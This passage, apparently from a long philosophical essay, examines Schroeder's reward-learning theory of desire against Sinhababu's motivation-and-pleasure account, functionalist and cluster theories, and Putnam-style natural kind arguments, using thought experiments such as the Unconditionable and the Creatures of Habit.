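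A third reader described a man who wants a glass of water and believes he can get one by asking the waitress, but is shot dead before he can ask. The original condition implies that he never wanted the water. The reader suggested saying that a person will act "ceteris paribus", or other things being equal, but worried that the definition would then depend too heavily on that phrase. Unless a philosopher can say which things have to be equal, the claim may be empty, because any failure to act could be put down to other things not being equal. Sinhababu was willing to add a clause about normal conditions. He was more reluctant to fall back on dispositions, which he found "dishonorably imprecise", though he admitted that he might end up there.

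The third reader also thought the second condition was too weak. He imagined someone who feels nothing when his chances of getting water rise or fall, or when he pictures a full glass, but who suffers a little when he vividly imagines that water is impossible to get. That single reaction meets the condition. Sinhababu accepted that such a person wants water, and asked the reader what he would require instead.

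In the 2008 dissertation, Sinhababu gives a more careful version, which he calls the Motivational Aspect. On this account, anyone with an active desire, and an active belief that she can satisfy it by some action, has a "motivational tendency" to perform that action. The tendency grows with the strength of the desire and of the belief. If she has a greater tendency to perform one action than any other, she begins that action. The term is technical and does not describe a feeling. A hungry man who knows that he could satisfy his hunger by killing and eating his friend has a slight tendency to do so, although he feels no urge to.

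This definition handles conflicting desires without an "other things being equal" clause. Sinhababu now thinks it would be a mistake to set such conflicts aside as abnormal, because a theory of desire ought to explain them. He still appeals to normal conditions to set aside interruptions from outside psychology, such as a ninja who beheads someone before she can act. Economists keep their laws even though a comet might wipe out the market, and he thinks philosophers can treat the ninja the same way.

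The Hedonic Aspect replaces the four alternatives with a single requirement. An active desire causes pleasure when its object comes to seem more likely, or when the person vividly perceives or imagines it, and displeasure in the opposite circumstances. Sinhababu (2018), in *Précis of Humean Nature*, gives the size of the first effect as a rough proportion:

pleasure ∝ strength of desire × increase in the probability of getting its object

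If the strength of Nora's desire for tea is 10, and her confidence that she will get tea rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when she finds a tin in the cupboard, her pleasure is proportional to 10 × 0.5, or 5. If she then finds the tin empty and her confidence falls back to 0.3, she feels a corresponding displeasure. Someone already certain of getting tea can get no more pleasure from rising confidence, but the taste of the tea is a vivid perception of what she wanted, and this also brings pleasure. Sinhababu can therefore explain why the diner enjoys a dessert he was sure of getting. The calculation resembles a prediction error, since both measure a change in what someone expects, but here it is used to predict a feeling and has nothing to do with learning.

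In the dissertation, Sinhababu says that these two aspects are necessary for desire and that its other usual features, such as directing attention, are contingent. He imagines the Absent-Minded, who pursue what they want while their thoughts are usually elsewhere, and judges that they still have desires. Human desires include both positive desires and aversions, a distinction he takes from Schroeder, but a creature could have only one of the two and still want things. Vivid images make human desires more powerful, and he sees no reason why this should be true of every possible creature.

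Sinhababu thinks that how a desire arises is contingent too. In his view, human beings can reason their way to a new desire only if they start from one they already have. He then describes Angels, who are born wanting nothing and become motivated to do something whenever they believe it would be right. This motivation moves and pleases an Angel as a desire would, so Sinhababu counts it as a desire despite its unusual origin.

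According to its précis, his book *Humean Nature* (2017) focuses instead on defending the empirical claim that desire drives all human motivation and practical reasoning. He uses the effects of desire on feeling and attention to explain how people deliberate. The claim about humans could be true even if some other creature could have desires without pleasure. So even if the book explains human deliberation well, the argument that pleasure is necessary to every possible desire has to come from thought experiments like those in the dissertation.

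The discussion notes *Neil Sinhababu* (2017) point out a problem with how the book treats the strength of desires. If stronger desires motivate people more because they are stronger, then a desire's strength can't simply be how much it motivates. Sinhababu could define strength as whatever underlies both motivation and pleasure. That would bring him a little closer to Schroeder, who also explains the visible effects of desire by something that underlies them.

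### Enough of many effects

Sinhababu's list is short, and a desire must have everything on it. Functionalists who follow David Lewis prefer a longer list and allow exceptions. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis proposed collecting the platitudes about the mind that everyone accepts and defining each mental state as whatever plays the role they describe. Since a few of the platitudes might be false, he required a state to fit only most of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests four main candidates for platitudes about desire. A person who wants something typically acts to get it, takes pleasure in seeming to have it, believes that it is good and attends to reasons for having it. Other platitudes are more general, for example that creatures tend to want what they need to survive.

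Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue in *In Defence of Folk Psychology* (1990) that the way people behave is already good evidence that something in them plays the ordinary roles of belief and desire. Neuroscientists may find out what that something is, but they are unlikely to find that nobody wants anything. If the reward system turned out to play the role of desire, functionalists could agree with Schroeder that human desires are states of that system. They would still disagree with him about creatures in which something else played that role.

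Donald Davidson's followers define desire without appeal to an internal state. On their view, a creature wants something if its behaviour as a whole shows enough of the pattern typical of desire for others to make good sense of the creature as wanting that thing. Alan Goldman's cluster theory also makes no single feature essential to desire.

Requiring two particular effects gives different results from requiring enough of many. Suppose a cluster theory requires any three of the four main features. Five combinations then count as desires, the complete set and the four sets with one feature missing. Under Sinhababu's rule, four combinations count, because action and pleasure are required and the other two features are optional. Only three combinations count under both. Real cluster theorists don't fix an exact number, and they may give some features more weight than others, so they can adjust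 their verdicts to fit particular cases.

The table uses the example of Nora's tea to show where the theories disagree. In it, "readiness to act" means she would do what she believed would get her tea, and "pleasure" includes what she feels when she imagines it.

| What is true of Nora | Action-based theory | Pleasure-based theory | Sinhababu's 2008 theory | Cluster theory with a threshold of three |
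|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness to act, pleasure, attention and a belief that tea is good | Wants tea | Wants tea | Wants tea | Wants tea |
| All of these except pleasure | Wants tea | Does not | Does not | Wants tea |
| All of these except readiness to act | Does not | Wants tea | Does not | Wants tea |
| Readiness to act and pleasure only | Wants tea | Wants tea | Wants tea | Does not |
| Readiness to act only | Wants tea | Does not | Does not | Does not |

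The fourth row is a problem for such a strict threshold. If Nora makes herself tea, enjoys it and looks forward to the next cup, she seems to want tea even if she thinks it is bad for her and seldom gives it any attention. A cluster theorist would probably give more weight to action and pleasure, which would bring the theory's verdicts closer to Sinhababu's. In the third row, an action theorist who relies on biological function could say that Nora does want tea if she is in a state whose function is to get her tea, even though it has failed to do so.

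In the second row, the two sides may partly be using the word "desire" differently. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, separates wanting something in a "merely behavioral sense", which is just being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. In 2005, Sinhababu allowed that "desire" might express two concepts, one for any state that pushes towards action and one only for states with a certain feeling. If so, he said, he was analysing the second. An action theorist could then be right about the first. Schroeder would not accept any of the verdicts in the table without first knowing whether tea contributes to Nora's learning signal.

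## Whether the word "desire" refers the way "water" does

Schroeder can defend his surprising theory only if the word "desire" refers to things in the way that Putnam thought "water" did. His argument has five steps:

1. People use "desire" for the states, whatever they turn out to be, that normally cause certain familiar effects, such as trying to get something and enjoying it.
2. In human beings, states of the reward system cause those effects.
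3. These states belong to a natural kind, and their role in reward learning is what makes them members of it.
4. "Desire" refers to everything that belongs to this kind and to nothing else, in imagined creatures as well as real ones.
5. So a creature could have a desire with none of the familiar effects, or show all of those effects without desiring anything.

Schroeder calls this way of studying the mind natural kindism. Pober, who also practises it, traces it to Paul Griffiths's 1997 work on the emotions. A natural kindist treats the familiar causes and effects of a mental state as its stereotype, and looks for whatever in the brain is responsible for them. If that is a single natural kind, he identifies the mental state with it. Whatever neuroscientists then learn about the brain state is also a discovery about the mental state. Suppose they found that the things people care about contribute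 less to the learning signal as people age. On Schroeder's theory, this would mean that people's desires weaken with age, even if older people pursued and enjoyed things as much as ever.

The first step leaves open which familiar effects matter. Most philosophers since Hume have assumed that desiring something is just being motivated to get it. Lauria and Deonna reply in *The Nature of Desire* (2017) that the everyday idea seems richer. When a man tells his friends he wants to see Juliet, he seems to be telling them more than that he is inclined to see her. On a rival view, which goes back at least to Aristotle, he sees something good in meeting her.

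If "desire" refers to whatever causes action, it may also cover habits and intentions, which cause action too. If it refers to a single thing that causes action, pleasure and the appearance of goodness, there may be no such thing. Schroeder looks for the common cause of action, pleasure and some effects on thought and attention, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds it in the reward system.

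### How the familiar effects become inessential

Functionalists can accept the first two steps. They disagree with Schroeder at the fourth because they think quite different states could be desires in another creature, if those states moved it to act and gave it pleasure in the right way.

Arpaly and Schroeder treat intrinsic desire as a natural kind. In a passage that Pober quotes, they write that this means intrinsic desires are whatever causes the actions, feelings and thoughts that people associate with the word. On this view, intrinsic desires "need not be … constituted by any of their most familiar effects".

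People can pick something out by a feature that is essential to it or by one that isn't. A teacher could introduce the number two as the number of moons that Mars has, or as the only even prime number. Two would still be two if Mars had three moons, but no number could be two without being even. Sinhababu points out that descriptions can pick out numbers in this way although nobody thinks number words work like "water". So even if people pick out desires by their effects on action and pleasure, those effects could still be essential to desire.

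Two other philosophers have used science to investigate the nature of desire, and both concluded that it involves pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carolyn Morillo used the same method as Schroeder and also settled on the reward system. But she thought that the release of dopamine there *is* pleasure, while Schroeder thinks it only causes pleasure. She concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, says that to desire something is to represent it with some pleasure built into the representation. When a person imagines doing something, brain networks that assess value respond with pleasure or displeasure, and this becomes part of how the person represents the outcome. If either philosopher is right, pleasure, a familiar effect of desire, is also part of its nature.

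Schroeder therefore needs to show that the kind's nature lies in learning and nothing else, and the comparison with water is weakest here. Water's structure explains why it is clear and wet. If Schroeder is right about the brain, the reward signal explains why Nora moves towards the kettle and why the first sip pleases her. But learning is just another effect of the signal, like the movement and the pleasure. The signal also makes Nora a little more likely to turn down a certain street next month, but that change doesn't explain why she enjoys her tea now.

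Schroeder can reply that scientists identify the signal by its mathematical role in learning, and that earlier learning produced many of the habits Nora now acts on. These points make learning a better candidate for the essence of desire than, say, the effects on attention. But a critic can still describe the same system as one that moves creatures towards things and also teaches them.

### Whether people would let the word follow the science

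In his dissertation, Sinhababu proposes a test of the claim that "desire" refers to the discovered kind. A man in 1750 who knew no chemistry could still have considered this question: if the liquid in the rivers is H2O, and this explains why it is clear and good to drink, would a similar liquid with a different structure be water? If Putnam is right about the word "water", the man should say no.

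The matching question about desire is whether creatures that couldn't learn from reward would want anything, assuming that reward signals explain why human beings act on their desires and enjoy satisfying them. If "desire" works like "water", people who have never heard of reward learning should again say no. Sinhababu thinks they would say yes, as long as the creatures otherwise acted and felt as people do. Neither he nor Schroeder can win by arguing about the neuroscience, because the question already assumes that reward signals play this role in humans.

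Sinhababu supports his answer by noting that philosophers usually think a mental state can be made of different things in different creatures, but don't think this about water. Schroeder can agree, because he allows a creature made of silicon to have desires if it learns from reward. Sinhababu makes the stronger claim that different *psychological* mechanisms could produce the motivation and pleasure, and that all of them would count as desire. This is true if desire is defined by its familiar effects, which is the point in dispute.

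Sinhababu doubts Putnam's verdict on water and believes that other possible liquids could be water. If he is right, Schroeder loses the example on which he modelled his theory. But people who would call XYZ water can also be expected to say that creatures without reward learning have desires, because they judge by familiar effects in both cases. Their judgement about the creatures is therefore poor evidence that "desire" refers differently from "water". Better evidence would come from people who agree with Putnam about water and with Sinhababu about desire.

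One can also accept only part of Putnam's view. *Externalism without Essentialism* separates his claim that the world outside the speaker helps determine what a word refers to from Kripke's claim that kinds have their natures necessarily, and calls Kripke's claim untenable given how scientists actually classify things. Someone could likewise agree that humans have been talking about states of the reward system all along, but deny that this settles whether creatures with no reward system can have desires. Sinhababu might accept such a view. In 2018, he cited Schroeder's work on the brain structures behind desire's effects on action and pleasure, without accepting Schroeder's theory of what desire is.

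A claim about what a word refers to is partly a claim about how people use it, so surveys could help. Psychologists have put stories like Twin Earth to people outside philosophy, and many say the strange liquid is water in one sense but not in another. Everyday usage is also mixed. Seawater is about 3.5 per cent salt, and a cup of weak tea contains much less dissolved matter, yet people call the seawater "water" and the tea "tea". If what "water" refers to depends on chemical structure only some of the time, showing that "desire" works like "water" would not be enough to support Schroeder's view.

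No published survey appears to have asked this kind of question about "desire" or "want". The nearest thing is an informal poll in Sinhababu's dissertation. He described the Neutrals, who behave like people but never feel pleasure or displeasure, to many philosophers and non-philosophers. They disagreed widely about whether the Neutrals have desires, and many felt torn. When he asked whether the Neutrals perform actions, everyone said yes without any sign of conflict. He infers that the concept of desire must involve more than causing action, because otherwise the two questions would have drawn similar answers.

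He doesn't report how many people he asked or how he chose them. The poll concerns pleasure, not learning, and he told people nothing about what causes pleasure in humans, so it can't show whether they would let a scientific discovery decide what the word applies to. In a better survey, researchers would tell one group that reward signals explain human action and pleasure, and tell another group that something else does. Both groups would then consider the same imagined creature, which acts and feels like a person but can't learn from reward. If "desire" works like "water", the first group should be less willing than the second to say that the creature wants things.

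Sinhababu admits that he has no conclusive argument that people can discover the nature of desire by reflection alone. But he thinks Schroeder used the most promising method, which is to identify desire with whatever actually explains the things desire is supposed to explain. If Schroeder's theory fails, he says, other theories that leave the nature of desire to science look unpromising too. That conclusion is too hasty, because those theories differ. Carruthers also appeals to science, but his theory makes pleasure essential to desire, so a creature that felt pleasure but couldn't learn from reward would be no obvious problem for it.

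### Two meanings of "reward"

Schroeder's other argument, from everyday talk about rewards, works only if learning theorists and ordinary speakers mean the same thing by "reward". Katz denies that they do. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he reports that the Oxford English Dictionary records no use of the word for a cause of reinforcement before twentieth-century behaviourist psychology. Schroeder maintains that common sense already recognised that rewards can work automatically, but Katz disagrees.

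Schroeder could try to close the gap by treating the ordinary word "reward" as the name of a natural kind. Wages, medals and pats on the head would make up its stereotype, and reinforcement would be its hidden nature. But then a medal would not be a reward if the soldier learned nothing from it, and a trace of sugar he never noticed might be one. Schroeder would also be relying on one disputed claim about reference to defend another.

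Sinhababu finds the same ambiguity in an argument about explanation. Nora fills the kettle because she wants tea. Schroeder says that if wanting tea just is being disposed to do such things, this explanation is trivial when it ought to be deep. He thinks his own theory avoids the problem because it defines desire by its connection to reward, which people find trivial, since nothing counts as a reward unless somebody wants it. Sinhababu answers that the connection is trivial only for rewards in the ordinary sense, and that nobody finds it trivial that desires drive a certain form of learning.

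He adds that some connections with desire ought to be trivial. It should be no surprise that someone who wants tea, and believes that filling the kettle will get it, has some tendency to fill the kettle. It can still be informative to learn that she filled it *because* she wanted tea, since she might have done it out of habit. So desire can still explain particular actions even if it is defined partly by its power to cause action.

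The argument in five steps survives these objections, because Schroeder could call the brain's learning signal by any other name.

### An essence that nobody has to discover

Writing as Neil the Ethical Werewolf in 2005, Sinhababu concluded that "desire" is not a natural kind term like "water", because the nature of desire is not hidden. A commenter agreed with him about the imagined creatures but questioned this conclusion. The commenter suggested that a natural kind is one that figures in laws of nature and supports predictions about new cases.

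The reader's example of an unnatural kind was "grue", a word philosophers invented for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is grue, but nobody should infer that the emeralds still in the ground are blue. "Green" supports predictions about emeralds and "grue" doesn't, but this difference has nothing to do with whether either colour has a hidden nature. Whether a kind is natural depends on how the world is, and whether its essence is hidden depends on what people know. The reader therefore thought that some natural kinds, possibly including desire, might have essences that aren't hidden.

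Catalysts show how this could work. A catalyst is a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. Chemists explain and predict a great deal by identifying catalysts, and may need years to learn how a particular one works. But they don't need to look for a further essence that makes it a catalyst, because to be a catalyst is to speed up a reaction in this way.

Arpaly and Schroeder's own definition of a natural kind allows for kinds defined by their effects. As Pober reports, they require only that scientists find a kind useful "for correct explanation, prediction, and control" of psychological phenomena. A state that combines with belief to cause action, and that also causes pleasure, might well meet this requirement. Sinhababu, for example, uses desire to explain why hungry people are pleased to hear that a good meal is coming, and why people who fear spiders are relieved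 when the spiders have gone. So Schroeder can't infer that desire's familiar effects are inessential just because desire is a natural kind.

Pober makes the related point that scientists identify the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation that connects them. In mammals, a circuit of dopamine cells in the midbrain is thought to play this role, but anything else that played it would also be a reward system. Chemists, by contrast, identify H2O by its composition. Schroeder thus proposes to replace a role that everyone knows with a role that scientists discovered, and his "hidden essence" is more like the proton-donating tendency of acids than the structure of water.

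Pober doubts that Arpaly and Schroeder need to leave action out of the definition of desire if desire is a matter of roles. He thinks they leave it out to distance themselves from action-based theories. But many of the original functionalists defined a mental state as the *typical* cause of its effects, and a typical cause can sometimes fail to produce them. On this view, a paralysed man can want a glass of water, because he is in a state that typically leads people to fetch one. Pober prefers this older view, though he says reward theories are compatible with either.

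The two views agree about the paralysed man but can disagree about a whole species. Schroeder allows that a creature could have desires even if it was by nature incapable of moving or feeling. If its whole species was like that, nothing in any member would typically cause action or pleasure, so a functionalist who looked only at that species would find no desires in it. Schroeder therefore needs the stronger claim that action and pleasure only help people find the kind that "desire" refers to.

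Defining mental states by roles that scientists discover can deny those states to other creatures because of trivial differences from human beings. Philosophers call this chauvinism, and the reader of the 2005 post illustrated it with the gambler's fallacy. People tend to think that after a long run of red at roulette, black is due. Suppose psychologists found that this error was built into the way human beings revise their beliefs, and philosophers then defined belief by the psychologists' theory. A species exactly like human beings except that it never made the mistake would count as having no beliefs.

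Schroeder can answer that the gambler's mistake doesn't explain the rest of what beliefs do, whereas the reward system is supposed to explain desire's effects on action and feeling. But if learning is only one of several effects of the reward signal, this answer defends the claim that the signal is essential to desire without showing that the learning is.

### If the familiar effects have two causes

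The argument so far rests on the assumption that a single kind of state causes the familiar effects. Jade turned out to be two minerals, and Griffiths argued that emotion is similar. As Pober explains, Griffiths identified anger and other "basic" emotions, in human beings and other mammals, with the workings of affect programs, which are mechanisms that each produce a whole set of typical responses, such as a faster heartbeat, adrenaline release and a facial expression. Griffiths thought that other, "higher" emotions depend on more sophisticated thinking. He concluded that emotion is at best two kinds, and that scientists should stop using the word in their explanations.

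If desire also had two very different causes, natural kindists could follow Griffiths and drop it from scientific psychology. Other people could still talk about what they want, as jewellers still sell jade. Or natural kindists could follow Putnam, who held that surface features determine what belongs to a kind when its members share no important hidden structure. Action and pleasure would then determine what counts as desire, as Sinhababu believes they do. The reward theory would be false in either case.

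Schroeder's own theory already divides desires into appetites and aversions. If the reward and punishment systems are separate, "desire" in his broad sense covers two neural kinds. He could reply that they belong to a single wider kind because both systems drive the same form of learning, one by strengthening dispositions and the other by weakening them. But this reply groups different brain systems by what they do. A critic could then also include a system that motivated a creature and gave it pleasure in the usual way but produced no learning.

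Carruthers makes a different distinction, between desires that involve feeling and goals, which he thinks many philosophers confuse with those desires. For example, a man who has decided to finish his tax return by Friday has a goal. He may work towards it all week without feeling anything like Nora's longing for tea, but people would still say that he wants to finish it. If his goal and her longing are states of different kinds, a theory of one may not be true of the other.

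Such discoveries would be less of a problem for a cluster theorist. In *What desires are, and are not*, Goldman argues that Arpaly and Schroeder have not neatly reduced desires to brain states, and that psychology could keep the concept of desire without such a reduction. On his view, psychologists could still explain Nora's trips to the kettle by her desire for tea, even if several different systems in her brain caused them.

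## Imagined creatures that cannot learn from reward, or do nothing else

In December 2005, writing as Neil the Ethical Werewolf, Sinhababu invented two species to test Schroeder's theory. The Unconditionable cannot learn from reward but otherwise live much as people do, so if they want things, reward learning isn't necessary for desire. The Creatures of Habit learn from reward just as people do but never act to get anything. Reward learning isn't sufficient for desire if these creatures want nothing. In both cases Sinhababu grants Schroeder's account of human beings, in which the reward system explains all the action and pleasure that people ordinarily attribute to desire.

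### The two species

The Unconditionable live on another planet. Reward and punishment can't strengthen or weaken their mental dispositions, but these creatures are born fully formed, with all the abilities that human beings need a reward system to acquire. They also have a conative state that explains much of their behaviour. When one of them is in this state towards an outcome and believes an action would bring it about, she performs the action. She feels as disappointed and frustrated as a human being would if she fails, and as excited and happy if she succeeds. Her behaviour and experience differ from ours only in any immediate effects that require a reward system.

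In his dissertation, Sinhababu describes working in a laboratory where a metal doorknob often gave him a mild shock. He soon found it very hard to touch the knob except through his shirt. An Unconditionable colleague would also avoid the knob, because she dislikes shocks and believes that the knob causes them. But if an electrician convinced her that it was now safe, she would take hold of it at once, while Sinhababu might still hesitate. She can change her mind when she gets new evidence, but she can't acquire this kind of reluctance.

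The Creatures of Habit have the same kind of reward system as human beings, but their mental lives are largely unlike ours. They regularly perform unintentional tics. They can also represent certain states of affairs, and if one of these happens to follow a tic, that sort of tic becomes more common. Suppose warmth is one of these states. If a creature scratches its ear and the sun then comes out, it will scratch its ear more often. It may also believe that it would be warm if it moved two feet to the left, out of the shade. But it never acts on such beliefs, so it would move into the sun only if moving left happened to be one of its tics.

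People sometimes behave like a Creature of Habit. Sinhababu has flicked his light switch so often on entering a dark room that he may do it even when he knows the power is out. But a person who wants light will then look for a candle, while a Creature of Habit would just keep flicking the switch.

Sinhababu judges that the Unconditionable have desires and the Creatures of Habit don't. He invited readers to post their intuitions, and two people commented. One shared his intuitions. The other wondered whether such creatures were likely to exist, and suggested that a definition might be good enough if it was right "almost all the time". Such a definition could serve as a rule of thumb, but Schroeder is trying to say what desire is in any creature that could have it.

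Sinhababu describes the Creatures of Habit less fully than the Unconditionable, and doesn't say whether the Creatures feel anything when the sun comes out. If warmth delights them and cold makes them miserable, a pleasure theorist will say that they want to be warm, even though they do nothing about it. To consider reward learning alone, we have to suppose that they also feel nothing. It is then much harder to see why anyone would think they have desires, except on theoretical grounds.

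### Whether the Unconditionable are like XYZ

Schroeder can accept the whole description of the Unconditionable and still deny that they want anything. He can reply that their conative state does for them what desire does for human beings but is a different kind of state, just as XYZ resembles water but is a different substance. On this view, anyone who calls the state desire is judging by the stereotype. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that desires only contingently cause impulses to act, so they have no reason to think that whatever causes such impulses must be a desire.

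However, people who deny that XYZ is water may still credit the Unconditionable with desires. Sinhababu is not an example, because he thinks XYZ could be water. But the anonymous reader who shared his intuitions about the creatures also thought that water has a hidden essence. One reader is very little evidence, though it is easy to see how someone could hold both views.

A variant of the story, not Sinhababu's own, makes the contrast plainer. Visitors to Twin Earth would stop calling the local liquid "water" once they had analysed it. In the variant, explorers spend ten years among the Unconditionable. They trade with them, console them when their plans fail and learn what each of them likes to eat. Then the expedition's doctor discovers that none of their hosts can learn from reward. The explorers would be surprised, but they would hardly conclude that their hosts had never wanted anything.

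Sinhababu takes reactions like this to show that desire has no hidden essence, but there are other possible explanations. Most people learn at school that water is H2O, but few have thought of reward learning as the explanation of why they want things. Readers may therefore forget the premise Sinhababu asked them to grant, and treat reward learning as just another fact about the brain. If so, they are not answering his question.

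His choice of words may also influence them. A person can be disappointed only about something she wanted, so anyone who agrees that the Unconditionable feel disappointment has already granted them desires. Schroeder could insist on a more neutral description, such as "a feeling exactly like disappointment". This probably wouldn't change many minds, because a creature with that feeling would still slump, sigh, and either wish things had gone differently or do something just like wishing.

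The neutral description also raises a problem for Schroeder, who thinks that pleasure represents the satisfaction of desires. An Unconditionable sports fan who leaps up when her team scores is in a state that feels just like joy. If it is joy, it represents the satisfaction of desires that, on his view, she doesn't have, so all the pleasures of her life are illusions. If it isn't joy, Schroeder has to say that she feels no pleasure either. Both answers are consistent, but each makes it harder to believe his verdict that she has no desires.

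The two cases also differ because people can imagine being one of the Unconditionable but not being a glass of XYZ. Readers who imagine being one find everything they would use to recognise a desire of their own. A defender of the reward theory may say that this misleads them, as the look of XYZ would mislead a thirsty visitor. But the visitor meant to talk about the same liquid as at home, so he has a reason to correct himself that doesn't depend on any philosophical theory. It is less clear that people who talk about what others want mean to talk about the same mechanism that they have themselves.

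Sinhababu complains that Schroeder underestimates how much his theory conflicts with common sense. Schroeder says that the theory doesn't require anyone to give up a prior conviction about desire. Sinhababu answers that people are already convinced that a creature could want things without being able to learn from reward, and could learn from reward without wanting anything. He thinks Schroeder has ignored his own warning to philosophers not to "drag up any old entity from the back pages" of a neuroscience journal and call it a desire.

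### Turning down the rate of learning

The next few variants are not Sinhababu's either. They are closer to ordinary human life, so it is harder for Schroeder to treat the creatures as alien.

Juan, the inexperienced dancer, had a learning rate of 0.2, so his expectation of a smile rose from 0 to about 0.89 over ten smiles. Suppose his sister has a learning rate of 0.001 and his cousin has a learning rate of 0. When a partner first smiles at each of them, the same signal in their brains gives all three the same pleasure and the same urge to go on dancing. But the sister's expectation hardly changes after each smile, and the cousin's stays the same however many smiles he gets.

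Arpaly and Schroeder define a desire's strength as the amount its object contributes to the learning signal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder mentions that a learning-based theory could instead measure strength by how much learning the desire's apparent satisfaction would cause. The table applies both measures to the first smile, which is worth 1 to each dancer.

| Dancer | Learning rate | Expectation after ten smiles | Strength of desire by contribution to the signal | Strength of desire by amount learned |
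|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juan | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.2 |
| His sister | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.001 |
| His cousin | 0 | 0 | No desire | No desire |

The cousin has no desire by either measure, because a signal counts as a reward signal only if it can change dispositions. By Arpaly and Schroeder's measure, a desire stays at full strength as the learning rate falls from 0.2 to 0.001, and disappears when the rate reaches 0. The other measure avoids this sudden drop, but it implies that the sister's desire for a smile is only a two-hundredth as strong as Juan's, even if she practises as hard as he does and enjoys the smiles as much.

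Schroeder might prefer to say that the cousin does want her partner to smile. The same cells send the same signal in her brain as in Juan's, and the only difference is that the signal no longer changes the connections it should. This is a sensible reply, but it concedes that a creature can have desires without being able to learn from reward. The comparison with XYZ would not help him here, because the cousin has the same state that causes action and pleasure in other people, which makes her more like a glass of H2O in which nothing will dissolve.

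Sinhababu's description leaves open whether the Unconditionable are like the cousin. They may have human reward signals but dispositions that never change, or a quite different mechanism may move and please them. Schroeder can compare their conative state to XYZ only if the mechanism is different.

### A mother who stops learning

Helen has two grown children. One night an illness destroys her ability to learn from reward but leaves her memory, reasoning, feelings and movements intact. The next morning she worries about her son's job interview and rings to wish him luck, and she is overjoyed when he gets the job. Strictly applied, the reward theory implies that the illness ended her desire for her children to thrive. Yet she has noticed no change in herself, and she rang her son for the same reason she would have given a week earlier.

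Schroeder has a reasonable reply to this version. He identifies a desire with the way a brain is organised, and a connection can survive when something blocks its effects. If a drug stopped Helen from learning for an afternoon, he wouldn't have to say that she was indifferent to her children during that time. If the damage is permanent, he can say that the connection still has the function of driving learning, as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

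But this reply won't work for the Unconditionable, because their conative states never had the function of teaching them anything. It also fails for Helen if surgeons replace her reward system with a device that motivates and pleases her in the same way but was never meant to produce learning. Schroeder must then say that the operation ended her desire for her children's welfare, even though neither she nor her children could tell. This verdict is harder to accept than the seemingly identical one about the Unconditionable, because Helen had the desire last week and still acts and feels as she did then.

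### Habits that look like desires

One can also change the Creatures of Habit step by step. Suppose reward has taught one of them to scratch only in the shade, and to shuffle left when the sun is on its left and right when the sun is on its right. It now spends most of the day in the sun, and anyone watching would say that it wants to be warm. Dretske explained the thirsty man's walk to the kitchen in much the same way.

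To find out whether the creature wants warmth, an observer could change its surroundings. Suppose the sun goes in and someone lights a fire behind a wall. The creature sees this and believes it would be warm behind the wall. If it stays where it is because it has no habit that fits the situation, it still seems to lack something that Dretske's thirsty man has, since he would try another door if he found that someone had moved the drinks. Reward learning can produce behaviour that closely resembles the pursuit of a goal, which may partly explain the appeal of a learning-based theory of desire.

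Pober mentions a human case of the same kind, the philosopher Warren Quinn's Radioman, who turns on every radio he comes across but gets no pleasure from doing so and can give no reason for it. Radioman is disposed to turn radios on, but he doesn't seem to want them on. Arpaly and Schroeder say their theory handles him correctly, because a disposition to act isn't enough for desire. Pober considers a modified Radioman whose reward system produces the right kind of signal, and nothing else, when he turns on a radio. The reward theory seems to imply that he does want the radios on. But the signal only strengthens a pointless habit, and it is hard to see how that could turn the habit into a desire.

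Schroeder could point out that in any real man such a signal would also bring pleasure, so people have no experience of anyone like the modified Radioman. That might explain why the verdict sounds odd, but it doesn't make the verdict correct. Schroeder also intends his theory to cover creatures that nobody has met.

### The charge of chauvinism

The reader of Neil the Ethical Werewolf's post who used the gambler's fallacy to illustrate chauvinism thought the case of the Unconditionable raised a similar objection. The reader compared excluding creatures because of a trivial difference to denying people equal rights because of their skin colour.

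The objection depends on the difference being trivial. Schroeder can fairly reply that reward learning is not trivial, since it shapes people's habits, skills and tastes throughout their lives, and he doesn't require it to take place in a brain like ours. But the Unconditionable have had from birth whatever abilities this learning would have given them. At any given moment, they differ from human beings mainly in how they came to be as they are and how they may change later. If one man learned French as a child and another woke up one morning speaking it just as well, it would be odd to say that only the first spoke French.

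A theory can also make the opposite mistake, called liberalism, of crediting creatures with mental states they don't have. If Sinhababu is right about both species, the reward theory is chauvinistic as well as liberal, which would suggest that Schroeder has picked the wrong feature to define desire. Sinhababu could be accused of chauvinism too, since he denies desires to creatures that act as people do but never feel pleasure or displeasure. But he at least excludes them for lacking something that many people already associate with wanting.

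How much this matters depends on what a theory of desire is for. Richard Chappell distinguishes three aims in his blog post *theorizing about desire* (2008): matching people's intuitive judgements, predicting and explaining behaviour, and identifying the desires whose fulfilment is good for a person. In his example, someone mistakes a plastic apple for a real one and feels tempted to eat it. Intuitively, that person wants to eat the apple, but if a desire must be something that it would be good for them to fulfil, they have no desire to eat it.

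If the aim is to match intuitions, the Unconditionable count heavily against Schroeder. If the aim is to predict behaviour, the result depends on how far ahead one wants to predict. A psychologist predicting what an Unconditionable will do this afternoon needs to know what she believes and what her conative states are directed at, as he would for a human being. To predict her habits in ten years' time, he also needs to know that reward won't alter them. A classification based on action and feeling is useful for short-run predictions about both species, and one based on learning is useful for long-run predictions. Neither fact shows that only one of these classifications deserves the name "desire".

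Schroeder's verdict has an unwelcome consequence for the third aim. If fulfilled desires are good for the person who has them, and the Unconditionable have no desires, then nothing can be good for them in this way, however hard they work for it and however happy it makes them. The reader's comparison with unequal rights seems most apt here. Schroeder could avoid the consequence by saying that fulfilling other conative states can be good for a creature too. But then desire, as he defines it, would matter less to ethics than people usually suppose.

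### Bratman, Brook and Latham

A more general version of the problem involves a creature in Schroeder's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that has desires but can neither move nor feel. It would lack even the tics of the Creatures of Habit. But it might still learn, because reward can alter perception as well as movement. Sinhababu gives the example of Braille. He gets no precise impression of the dots' pattern when he runs his finger over them in a lift, but blind readers do, because each success in making out a word has rewarded them for feeling the dots more exactly. A motionless creature might similarly get better at hearing rain, and according to Schroeder's theory it would do so partly because it wanted rain.

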